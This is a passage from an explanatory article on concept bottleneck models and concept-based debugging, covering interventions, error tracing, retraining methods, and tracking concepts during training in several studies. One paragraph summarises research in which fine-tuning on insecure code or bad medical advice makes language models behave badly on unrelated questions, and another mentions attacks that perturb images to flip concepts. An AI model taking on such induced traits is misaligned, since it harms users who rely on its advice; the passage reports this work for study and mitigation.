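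This makes sense because concept accuracy describes the concept predictor, while the effect of an intervention also depends on how the label predictor responds to corrected values. In sequential and joint models, the label predictor was trained on predicted values, and true values may be unlike those inputs. The independent x-ray model, whose label predictor was trained on true values, was slightly worse than the others without interventions but better once all 10 concepts were corrected. Low concept accuracy is therefore a good reason to distrust interventions, but high accuracy does not guarantee that they will help, so a practitioner who plans to use them should test them directly.

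### Changing the backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to their caveat about skewed data. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species always appeared against its own kind of place. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, were on forest paths. For testing, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

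The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds in the new places, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. They don't expect this to hold for every list of concepts or every kind of change. A concept that belonged to only one species would be as closely tied to a background as the species itself.

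The bottleneck models' concept error rates were 6.9% to 7.2%, about twice as high as on the original photographs. With 112 concepts, that is about eight wrong concepts per bird instead of fewer than four. Some of the increase may come from the pasting, which could make birds harder to see, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relying on backgrounds. But a held-out set with the same pairings of bird and background as the training set would not have revealed any such reliance.

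### Concept accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report held-out concept accuracy, though often only as an average. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* gives one figure per dataset: 94.86% for CUB, 88.38% for Derm7pt (2,000 images of skin lesions) and 99.71% for RIVAL10 (26,000 images of everyday objects and animals). Derm7pt has only seven concepts, so a separate score for each would have taken little space and could have shown which clinical signs the model misses.

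The same work tests how much concept errors matter by pushing randomly chosen concept values to the wrong side of 0.5 and measuring the loss in task accuracy. A label predictor that compares all the concept values with a template for each class lost less accuracy than logistic regression, which adds up weighted concept values, but needed slightly more corrections to fix a wrong output. As in the x-ray experiment, the effect of the same concept errors can depend on the label predictor.

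Sinha and Zhang treat the 2020 bottleneck model as the founding work of its field, but they list unpredictable interventions among its main weaknesses. They also describe attacks that slightly change an image to add or remove a predicted concept while keeping the final output the same. The "possible inputs" in the original argument include such images, but an ordinary held-out set probably doesn't.

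Developers have also applied this approach to language models. Guide Labs, a developer of interpretable models, built Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights and a layer with 33,732 named concepts, mostly topics such as Mediterranean cuisine. This layer isn't a strict bottleneck, because the output also depends on about 100,000 features that the model learns without concept labels, and on a remainder that neither group captures.

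Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the model's concepts are scored. The concept labels apply to short passages, while the model gives a probability $k_{c,t}$ that concept $c$ is present at each token $t$ (a word or part of a word). The probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is

$$p_c = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t}).$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. The concept loss compares $p_c$ with the label on held-out passages and combines the results for all concepts into one number. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, also gives a single figure for detecting the named concepts in held-out text, an AUC (presumably the area under the ROC curve) of 96.2%.

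Neither figure shows how well the model detects any particular concept, which matters when the list of concepts is this long. In one test, the separate model that supplies the concept labels assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If Steerling-8B's cut-off wrongly passed 1% of the absent concepts, there would be about 337 false alarms per passage. The labels are also uncertain. When Guide Labs had another language model rate their relevance from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.94. Close agreement with these labels is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than agreement with careful human judgements.

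During the main training run, Guide Labs saved a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens and found that the concept loss fell early and then slowly rose slightly. Because this loss is an average, it can't show whether many concepts got slightly worse or a few got much worse. Here too, detecting a concept and responding to an intervention on it were separate abilities. On a late checkpoint, the team tried to steer the text towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each one's direction to the network's activations. About a third never became active, however strongly the team pushed. The team associates this failure with less frequent concepts and attributes it to training that never included such changes. It later trained the model to respond to them.

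### What the estimate depends on

Held-out accuracy is a sound estimate of alignment only if the held-out examples resemble the inputs people will give the model. For knee x-rays, that could mean measuring concept accuracy on images from hospitals and machines that supplied no training data. A random split of one collection tests whether the model has memorised its training examples, but not whether it would be accurate on a different collection.

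The concept labels also have to be correct. In the x-ray data, two radiologists graded joint-space narrowing, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but only one graded each of the other eight findings that Koh and colleagues used. Disagreeing with that radiologist's mistakes can therefore lower a model's score, and reproducing the radiologist's habits can raise it. On CUB, all images of a species share the same concept labels, which can inflate the scores because a model that recognises the species can predict every label.

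Finally, the value that the label predictor receives must carry information only about its own concept. Accuracy compares a yes-or-no prediction with the concept label, so it can't detect anything else in the value. If joint training has put information about the species into the logit for "black wing", the label predictor can use it without changing the concept's accuracy.

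## Tracing wrong outputs to wrong concepts

When a concept bottleneck model names the wrong bird, the concept predictor may have failed to detect a striped wing, or the label predictor may have predicted the wrong species from correct concepts. A practitioner can distinguish these errors by giving the label predictor the true concept values instead of the predicted ones and checking which outputs change.

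### Replacing every concept

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 held-out images wrong. The practitioner replaces every predicted concept with its true value on all 1,000 images and reruns the label predictor.

| | Right with true concepts | Wrong with true concepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with predicted concepts | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong with predicted concepts | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

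The concept predictor caused the errors in the 150 repaired cases, since the label predictor gave the right answer once it had the right concepts. The other 50 probably stayed wrong because the label predictor combines the concepts badly, a recorded label is wrong, or the list omits a concept the task needs. Some of the 50 may also have concept errors, but correcting those didn't fix the output.

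To narrow this down, the practitioner can look for an example that has the same true concepts as one of the 50 but a different correct output. No label predictor can get both right, so either a label is wrong or the concept list is too short. If no such example exists, the practitioner can fit a more flexible label predictor to the true concepts in the training set. If it gets the image right, the original label predictor was probably the problem.

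The 30 outputs that became wrong suggest that the label predictor was using more than the concepts. Suppose the model gave "striped wing" a value of 0.93 and the true value is 1. The yes-or-no answer is the same, so if replacing 0.93 with 1 changes the output, the label predictor was relying on the exact value, which may contain leaked information. The practitioner can check for this by rounding the model's predictions to 0 or 1 before correcting any of them. If an output becomes wrong after rounding, it depended on the exact values. If it becomes wrong only after the true values are substituted, either it depended on concept errors, perhaps because the label predictor had learned to compensate for them, or the "true" values are themselves wrong.

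Reporting only the change in accuracy would hide these 30 cases. Accuracy rises 12 points, from 80% to 92%, because repairs add 15 points and new errors subtract 3.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another check, which is to pair a concept predictor with a label predictor from a different model that uses the same concepts. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the concept predictor and its original label predictor had adapted to each other through leakage or spurious encodings of the concepts.

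Some newer designs represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single value, which leaves more room for information to bypass the named concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to changes in the concepts, whether those changes are corrections or deliberate errors. If correcting concepts fixes few outputs, a practitioner can therefore try setting them to wrong values too. If the outputs still hardly change, the label predictor is probably getting its information some other way.

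The usual bird labels make this analysis look better than it should, because they describe the species and not the individual photograph. Many of the resulting "repairs" therefore provide little evidence of what the concept predictor could have detected in the image. Replacing only the visible concepts, as Koh and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

The same comparison works on some models that have no bottleneck. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on a task that depends on shape, texture and pattern. In one condition, the model reasons from a text description listing the true attributes. In another, the description lists the attributes the model read from the images. The difference in balanced accuracy shows how much accuracy the model loses by misreading the images. In a further condition, an ordinary program reasons from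 the model's readings, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning.

### Replacing one concept at a time

To find which concepts cause the errors, the practitioner takes each wrong output, replaces one concept's predicted value with its true value, leaves the other concepts as predicted, and counts how many outputs become correct. Related concepts, such as the possible wing colours, are still replaced together and count as one. Ranking concepts by this count can give a very different order from ranking them by accuracy. A concept that is wrong in 100 images may account for two wrong outputs because the label predictor gives it little weight, while one that is wrong in 20 images may account for 15.

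The counts for single concepts don't have to add up to 150. Correcting either the wing colour or the beak shape may fix the same output, which then counts twice. Another output may need both corrections, so it counts for neither concept. To catch these combined errors, a practitioner can start from all the true values and put back one predicted value at a time. If putting back a concept's predicted values makes many outputs wrong, that concept causes errors even when all the others are correct.

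The order of corrections also matters if an expert has time for only a few. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing which concepts to correct first. For the same number of corrections, an informed choice could cut task error to less than a tenth of the existing baseline's, though the benefit varied a lot with how the corrections were grouped.

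A table with concepts as rows and true classes as columns shows whether a concept causes trouble for only a few classes, which a single count can't show. Each cell gives the share of that class's images in which the concept is wrong. If the model misses "striped wing" in 18 of 25 photographs of one sparrow but rarely in any other species, the practitioner knows which photographs to look at. A second table, of true against predicted classes, shows which pairs of species the model confuses, and the concepts that differ between the two are the first to check. Within a group of concepts such as belly colour, a table of true against predicted values can show, for example, that the model often predicts red for a rufous belly.

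With 112 concepts and 200 species, the first table has 22,400 cells, so most will contain very few errors. It usually makes sense to start with the concepts that account for the most repairs and the classes with the most wrong outputs. *CB-SLICE* (2026) automates part of this work. It uses interventions to find error-prone concepts, then groups the failures into "slices", sets of examples that the model gets wrong for a similar reason.

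### Getting the true values

Tracing wrong outputs to wrong concepts requires true concept values for the failing cases. A labelled held-out set already has them, but failures that users report after release don't. Labelling 112 concepts in 200 images takes 22,400 judgements, or fewer if annotators answer one question per group of related concepts, such as "What colour is the wing?" The practitioner also needs labels for a random sample of the correct outputs, to estimate how many would become wrong if the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. Annotators should not see the correct class, or they may record what that species usually looks like instead of what the image shows.

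The annotators also need to be more accurate than the model. Skirzyński and colleagues intervened using perfect labels, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that looked at the image. If a model gets a concept right in 97% of images, replacing its predictions with the simulated expert's answers would raise that concept's error rate from 3% to 20%. The analysis would then attribute some of the expert's mistakes to the label predictor.

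Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method for ordinary networks that uses a library of concept directions. For an image the network gets wrong, the method needs the correct output but not the image's true concepts. For everyday photographs, they defined 170 concepts, trained a linear classifier for each on 100 images with the concept and 100 without, and kept the 168 concepts whose classifiers reached at least 70% accuracy on held-out images.

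Let $b(x)$ be the activations for the misclassified image, $t$ the remaining layers of the network, and $\tilde{c}_i$ the direction for concept $i$, scaled to the largest amount of that concept in the images used to learn it. The method looks for a small set of weights $w_i$ that minimises

$$L\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_i |w_i| + \beta\,\lVert w \rVert_2,$$

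where $L$ is the loss on the correct class $y$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ penalise large changes and changes to many concepts. Limits on each weight keep the search from adding a concept that the image already shows or removing one that it lacks. If a network calls a zebra an African hunting dog, a large positive weight on "stripes" means that adding stripes would make the right answer more likely.

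Abid and colleagues tested this on networks with known flaws. They trained each network on five kinds of animal, with one class always shown with the same object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They report that the method could identify the built-in shortcut from a single misclassified image. The method shows which concepts the network relies on, but finding out which ones it got wrong still requires knowing each concept's true value in the image. For example, when the method suggests adding snow to a picture of a dog on grass, it isn't correcting a concept error, because the picture has no snow.

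### Which correction each fault needs

After finding the source of an error, the practitioner chooses a repair. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for making this choice one decision at a time. It covers both bottleneck models and models that discover their own concepts.

1. Check whether the available concepts include a good subset that is sufficient to determine the correct output. The concepts should be meaningful, easy to interpret and roughly independent of each other.
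2. If they do, correct the weights. Relevant concepts should count according to their importance, and irrelevant ones should have a weight near zero.
3. If they don't, correct the concepts by supplying labels for them or by marking the parts of the input that a concept should depend on.

In the worked example, the third step applies to the 150 repaired cases, because the right concepts were on the list but the model predicted them badly. The second step applies to the other 50 if the label predictor was at fault. If the list was too short, the model needs a new concept, and adjusting the weights on the existing ones won't be enough.

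Bontempelli and colleagues warn that labels alone may not fix a concept, because biased labels can make it depend on something else in the same images. They also warn that penalising a concept may not work if the model learns its own concepts. In their example, half the images in a class contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle, but every training image also happens to contain a yellow square. A model with two concepts for this class can use the square as concept 1. If the builder penalises concept 1, the model can learn the square again as concept 2.

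Their solution is to keep a memory $M$ of the rejected concepts and penalise anything similar to them:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{c \in M} \sum_j w_j^2\, \kappa(c, c_j).$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight on current concept $j$, and $\kappa$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. A concept with a weight of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 to the yellow square adds 0.225 to the penalty, regardless of how the concepts are numbered. A similarity measure that only counts how often two concepts occur together would treat "wheel" and "license plate" as nearly the same, because both are active on pictures of cars. Comparing where in the image they are active works better.

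This was a proposal without experiments. Feedback on concepts also can't fix a network that is too small or whose training failed to converge.

### Removing a concept and retraining

A model may also detect a concept correctly but use it when it shouldn't. For example, a classifier of water and land birds may correctly detect a beach in the photograph but wrongly rely on it to classify the bird. Correcting concept values doesn't help here. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) developed CBDebug for this problem and tested it on models that learn without concept labels.

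An expert first looks through the model's concepts, which appear as short phrases or example image patches, and marks the ones to remove. Deleting them may not be enough, because the remaining concepts may still carry some of the same information, and the model may have relied on the deleted concepts so heavily that it never learned to use the good ones. Ordinary retraining on the same data can bring the problem back. In one model, retraining after the removal of "beach", "harbor" and "lake" put "water" among the top concepts for waterbirds.

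CBDebug uses the removed concepts to change the training data in three steps.

1. Score every training image for each removed concept, using the model's own concept predictor. Nobody has to label the images by hand.
2. Give each image a weight that breaks the link between the removed concepts and the classes. To do this, train a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If $\eta$ is its estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. With one user's feedback, waterbirds on land got an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6.
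3. Add unwanted concepts to images with low weights, without changing their class labels. A waterbird on water might get a patch of bamboo, so that bamboo no longer indicates a landbird.

The builder then retrains the model on the altered, weighted images.

Enouen and Galhotra tested PIP-Net, which learns 100 to 200 concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, which uses roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words. Six computer science students marked concepts for both models on two datasets, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, did the same for Post-hoc CBM on four. The four datasets are Waterbirds (water or land birds, with misleading backgrounds), MetaShift (cats or dogs, indoors or outdoors), CelebA (blonde or dark hair, linked to gender) and ISIC (benign or malignant skin lesions, with distractions such as rulers and ink marks).

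Every row except ISIC's gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and misleading feature where the model does worst. On Waterbirds, one such group is waterbirds on land, and the training set has only 56 of them. ISIC has too many combinations for this measure, so its row gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage, where guessing scores 50. "Retrain" means removal followed by ordinary retraining. ProtoPDebug is an earlier method that penalises a model for responding to rejected image patches.

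| Model, dataset and feedback | Original | Remove only | Retrain | ProtoPDebug | Weights only | Added concepts only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds, people | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift, people | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds, people | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | – | 55.6 | 25.9 | 51.9 |
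| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift, people | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | – | 87.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | – | 61.9 | 32.9 | 58.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | – | 84.1 | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| Post-hoc CBM, CelebA, GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | – | 53.3 | 38.9 | 51.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ISIC, GPT-3.5 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 37.7 | – | 52.6 | 18.6 | 58.0 |

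CBDebug beat the original model in every row. Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little but made Post-hoc CBM worse on every dataset except ISIC. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that a model with so few concepts had relied on the shortcut instead of the useful ones.

The evidence for using the full method rather than only part of it is weaker. Weighting the images without adding concepts to them did better than the full method in three of the eight rows. Results also varied a lot between runs, with CBDebug's standard deviation reaching 16.2 points for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds with human feedback. On ISIC, a score of 58.0 is still not much better than guessing. On CelebA, the worst group improved, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

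The students agreed closely about which of PIP-Net's image patches to remove, but their average agreement on Post-hoc CBM's text concepts was only 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. Retraining still often helped. The method also treats a concept as unwanted for the whole task, so it can't keep "snow" for one class and remove it for another.

### Tracing a concept to training examples

If a concept is wrong or unwanted, the builder may want to know which training examples produced it. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained 20 copies of a small image network on a tenth of ImageNet. They fitted linear probes for two concepts, "snake" and a visual pattern in which fine detail, such as fur, meets a smooth area. They then scored each training image's influence on the probes using TRAK, which estimates how much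 a training image affects a prediction.

In a deeper layer, the top-scoring images for "snake" showed whole snakes, while in an earlier layer they showed textures common on snakes. The builder can therefore use these images as a hint about what a probe responds to at each layer.

Konz and colleagues tested whether the concepts depended on a few images by removing the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 top-scoring images, retraining the networks and fitting new probes. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept, even when they removed 10,000 images, roughly 8% of the training set. They conclude that concept learning is spread across many examples. If they are right, a builder can't expect to remove an unwanted concept by deleting the few images that seem most responsible for it.

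The test set for the visual pattern had only 20 images, though, so each image changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Konz and colleagues also left the probes' training images unchanged, so even a network that had seen few snakes might have learned enough about shapes and textures for a probe to separate snakes from other things.

Removing data had a clear effect when the examples came from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrow dataset. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned language models on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such faults can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. They represented a trait such as "evil" as a direction $v$ in the activations and estimated the influence of each training example $z$ on it:

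$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The first factor is how the trait's activation on a test input $x$ changes with the weights $\theta$, and the last is how the loss on $z$ changes with them. The matrix $H$ accounts for the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, an example scores high if learning from it would also strengthen the trait.

Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model rate the results. The trait became substantially weaker in every setting, and retraining on only the most influential examples strengthened it. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds. A simpler score, the dot product of $v$ with an example's activations, took 57 seconds and worked about as well in many settings. But the simpler score can be misleading when an example resembles what the model already produces, because training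 on that example would change little.

If the search turns up wrong concept labels or bad examples in a bottleneck model's training data, the builder can correct them and retrain. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead estimates the retrained model directly, with less computation, after someone corrects concept labels or removes concepts or examples. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error of such an estimate that grows in proportion to the number of examples removed. The estimate is therefore better suited to removing a few bad examples than a large part of the dataset.

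## The case for watching concepts during training

Tracking each concept's accuracy during training can reveal differences that the final scores don't show. Suppose "striped wing", "hooked beak" and "red belly" all end training at 85% balanced accuracy. The curve for "striped wing" levelled off early, the one for "hooked beak" was still climbing when training stopped, and the one for "red belly" reached 93% before falling back. More training would probably improve accuracy on "hooked beak" but not on "striped wing", and an earlier checkpoint would be more accurate on "red belly".

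Plotting concept curves can also reveal a fault while there is still time to act on it. Halfway through a run, a builder can lower the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights), correct the concept labels, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop and save the remaining cost. There is good evidence that the curves contain extra information, but less evidence that they give useful early warnings, because most studies described a training run without trying to change it.

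### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and predicts the result of the game and the probability of each possible next move. A search procedure uses both predictions to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues tracked human chess concepts through a training run of one million steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

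The concept labels came from computer programs. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as threats, mobility and king safety, as well as the overall position. McGrath and colleagues also wrote code for 116 more specific concepts, including forks, pins and pawn structures. Using programs avoids careless human labelling, but a network's estimate of how serious a threat is can differ from Stockfish's without being wrong.

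The positions came from 100,000 human games and were the same at every checkpoint. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as its play improved, so a change in the score might have come from the positions rather than the network. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions had the concept.

They fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint. For a graded concept, the probe minimises

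$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(v \cdot h_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \alpha\Big(\sum_i |v_i| + |b|\Big),$$

where $h_n$ is the activation vector for position $n$, $c_n$ is the concept's value, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each of the 20 layers has 16,384 activations. The penalty pushes most of the weights in $v$ to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of them.

McGrath and colleagues scored graded concepts by $R^2$ and yes-or-no concepts by twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0, 90% accuracy scores 0.8, and perfect accuracy scores 1. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board input and to random target values. They plotted each concept's scores on a grid of layers against training steps.

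| Concept | How its score changed |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score | Very low at first, rose substantially after 16,000 steps, level from 128,000. From 64,000 steps, $R^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Many other concepts | Began to rise at about 32,000 steps |
| Each player's piece count | High at every layer from the start, and readable from the input |
| Difference between the piece counts | Readable only after training |
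| Threats and material imbalance | In the well-trained network, peaked in an early layer and dropped sharply in later ones |
| Pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low even at its peak |

The network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly around 32,000 steps, so the rising curves seem to reflect a real change in how it played. A second training run gave very similar curves.

The drop in later layers is not necessarily a fault. The network may use threats in an intermediate calculation and then discard the information, or it may encode threats in a way that a linear probe can't read. Anyone who probed only the last layer would have underestimated how much the network represented.

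The low scores are harder to interpret. A disproportionate number of them involve pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that their probes are the cause. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, and a probe with few non-zero weights may be unable to account for them all.

Individual errors can help explain why a curve levels off below a perfect score. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where, at the last checkpoint, the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its score for a single position doesn't need to account for the capture, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little. More training probably wouldn't remove this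 kind of disagreement.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also uses the concept values to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of each position at successive checkpoints. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. These are still correlations, but unlike a probe's accuracy, they relate the concepts to the network's output.

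### When the test set has to change

A fixed test set works only if the concept labels depend on the input alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. For each square, one concept was the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the other was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label was "never" if the player would not make that move again. As the network improves, it plays the same starting puzzle differently, so the puzzle's labels can change between checkpoints.

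Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. They ran each checkpoint to collect new data, then trained and tested new probes on that data. With this method, a change in the score may come from the data rather than the network. For example, if a better player takes shorter routes, more squares get the label "never", and always guessing "never" becomes more accurate. To keep the most common label from having too much influence on the score, they used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. A practitioner can also start every checkpoint on the same puzzles and recompute the baseline each time.

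Most of the rise in the concept scores came early in training. As they rose, the player also benefited more from extra time. Bush and colleagues measured this benefit by making the player stand still for five steps and counting how many more of 1,000 puzzles it then solved. Two quantities that both increase during training will correlate even if they are unrelated, so this correlation is weak evidence that the network used the concepts.

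Their interventions on the fully trained network are more convincing. They added the probes' concept directions to its activations to make it take a longer route than usual. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts to redirect the player and 80.6% of attempts to redirect a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions. So at least by the end of training, the probes detected something that affected the network's moves.

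### Texture concepts in an image network

Following many concepts through training can require a lot of computation. Schmalwasser and colleagues' FastCAV method reduces this computation by calculating each concept's direction $v$ from means instead of training a classifier. The boundary between "present" and "absent" passes through $\mu$, the mean activation over the concept images and random images combined, so the constant in the score is $b = -v \cdot \mu$.

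Schmalwasser and colleagues report that their method finds concept directions 46.4 times faster than the usual classifier on average, and up to 63.6 times faster, with similar accuracy. The average times they list for ResNet-50 imply a larger speed-up, from 135.4 seconds per direction to 1.1 seconds. At those rates, tracking one concept in four layers against 100 sets of random images would take about seven minutes per checkpoint instead of 15 hours.

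Researchers used FastCAV to track textures such as "striped" and "polka-dotted" while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. They measured concept accuracy for each texture after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Each time they divided the learning rate by ten, the average concept accuracy and the accuracy on the ImageNet test images both jumped.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that the network learns to use relevant concepts for its predictions. But the lower learning rate may have improved both scores separately, so the timing doesn't show that better concepts caused better predictions. In this run, the average concept curve also showed no problem that test accuracy didn't show.

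The results for each concept and layer were more informative. Over all of training, "wave" ranked first among the textures in the first of the network's four blocks of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

### Runs that failed

Two tools from 2023 track which concepts a network's neurons (its individual units) respond to during training. They measure how varied these concepts are, not how accurately the network predicts any particular concept.

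In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed ConceptEvo, which first finds the ten images that activate each neuron most strongly. It then places neurons that respond to the same images close together in a space that all checkpoints share. If the neurons spread out, the network is detecting many different things. Park and colleagues measured the spread by differential entropy, which is higher when the positions vary more and can be negative. The table compares a normal run with three in which they set the learning rate too high.

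| Network | Learning rate | Diversity, with epoch in brackets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.01 (normal) | 1.10 (0), 1.90 (5), 2.06 (21), 2.09 (207) | Trained well |
| VGG16 | 0.05 instead of 0.01 | 1.89 (3), 1.48 (12), −1.80 (13), −1.80 (14) | No recovery after 40 more epochs |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 instead of 0.004 | 1.83 (13), 1.64 (14), 1.59 (15), 1.52 (16) | Accuracy dropped, recovery judged unlikely |
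| InceptionV3 | 1.5 instead of 0.045 | 1.82 (4), 1.32 (70), 1.54 (71), 1.80 (100) | Accuracy dropped, then recovered |

In the failed VGG16 run, Park and colleagues saw neurons lose their more complex concepts before accuracy reached zero. They suggest stopping a run when the damage to diversity is severe. Placing the neurons of a new checkpoint takes about an hour, less than one epoch of ConvNeXt training, so a builder could do it during the run.

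However, these numbers don't give a threshold for stopping. InceptionV3 fell to 1.32 and recovered, while ConvNeXt was still at 1.52 when Park and colleagues judged that it probably wouldn't recover. Accuracy was also falling in the failed runs, so it is unclear how much earlier a builder would have spotted the failures by watching diversity.

Park and colleagues also made two networks overfit, or learn their training examples without doing well on new ones. As VGG16's training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, its neurons moved only 61% as far as in the normal run. ConvNeXt's neurons moved 95% as far. An ordinary comparison of training and test accuracy showed the overfitting more clearly, since the overfitted VGG16 got 99% of its training images right but only 37% of the test images.

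Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, find the words that best describe what each neuron responds to and use them to give the neuron a position $u_j$. Each concept word $a$ on a list $A$ also has a position, $f(a)$. The anchor distance is the average distance from a concept on the list to the nearest neuron:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \min_j \lVert u_j - f(a) \rVert.$$

A low anchor distance means that most of the listed concepts have a neuron close by. In a normal run of a scene classifier, neurons detected mainly lines and textures at first and later spread out to objects and scenes. When Khan and colleagues kept the learning rate too high, the neurons stayed clustered and the anchor distance was 0.47 instead of 0.38. The failure was also clear from the final accuracy of 3%, but the clustering shows that the network had barely progressed beyond simple patterns.

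Neither tool is a substitute for separate concept curves. A network could stop detecting striped wings while its neurons became more diverse overall.

### The usual order of learning

To judge whether a concept is late, a practitioner needs to know when it usually appears. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on the same text but with different random starting weights. Every 100 steps, they ran 96 tests of grammar and meaning. The tests need no probe, because each one counts how often the model gives an acceptable sentence a higher probability than an unacceptable one paired with it.

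By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 of the tests. For each model, Evanson and colleagues ranked these tests by how many steps the model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743, higher than in any of 1,000 comparisons with shuffled rankings. The models therefore learned the concepts in a similar but not identical order. A builder with curves from several earlier runs could notice when a concept comes much later in the order than usual, but a small delay may be chance.

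Under the 90% rule, a test that ends at 60% accuracy counts as acquired at 54%, which is barely above chance. Evanson and colleagues trained only one type of network on one fairly small collection of text, so the order of acquisition may differ for other networks or texts.

Tests of whether verbs agree with their subjects show why it helps to plot accuracy separately for different kinds of sentences. In "The cats near the dogs are asleep", a model can choose "are" by matching the verb to the nearest noun. In "The cats near the dog are asleep", the same shortcut gives the wrong verb. For the most difficult type of sentence, overall accuracy rose above chance, but accuracy on the sentences where the shortcut fails did not. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above 75% on those sentences.

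Accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply at the start of training and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs dropped and then rose. The models had started with a bias toward plural verbs. Someone who plotted only the plural sentences might have concluded that the models were forgetting grammar.

These studies predate the frontier models of 2026, so they don't show whether the developers of those models plot or publish such curves. For Steerling-8B, a fairly small model, Guide Labs reported only the average concept loss during training.

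### Reading the shape of a curve

The same curve can have several causes, so its shape is mainly useful for choosing what to test next. In the last column, "experiment" means a study found that the cause produced this pattern or a similar one, and "heuristic" means the explanation is a reasonable guess without a direct test.

| Curve | Possible causes | Next test | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
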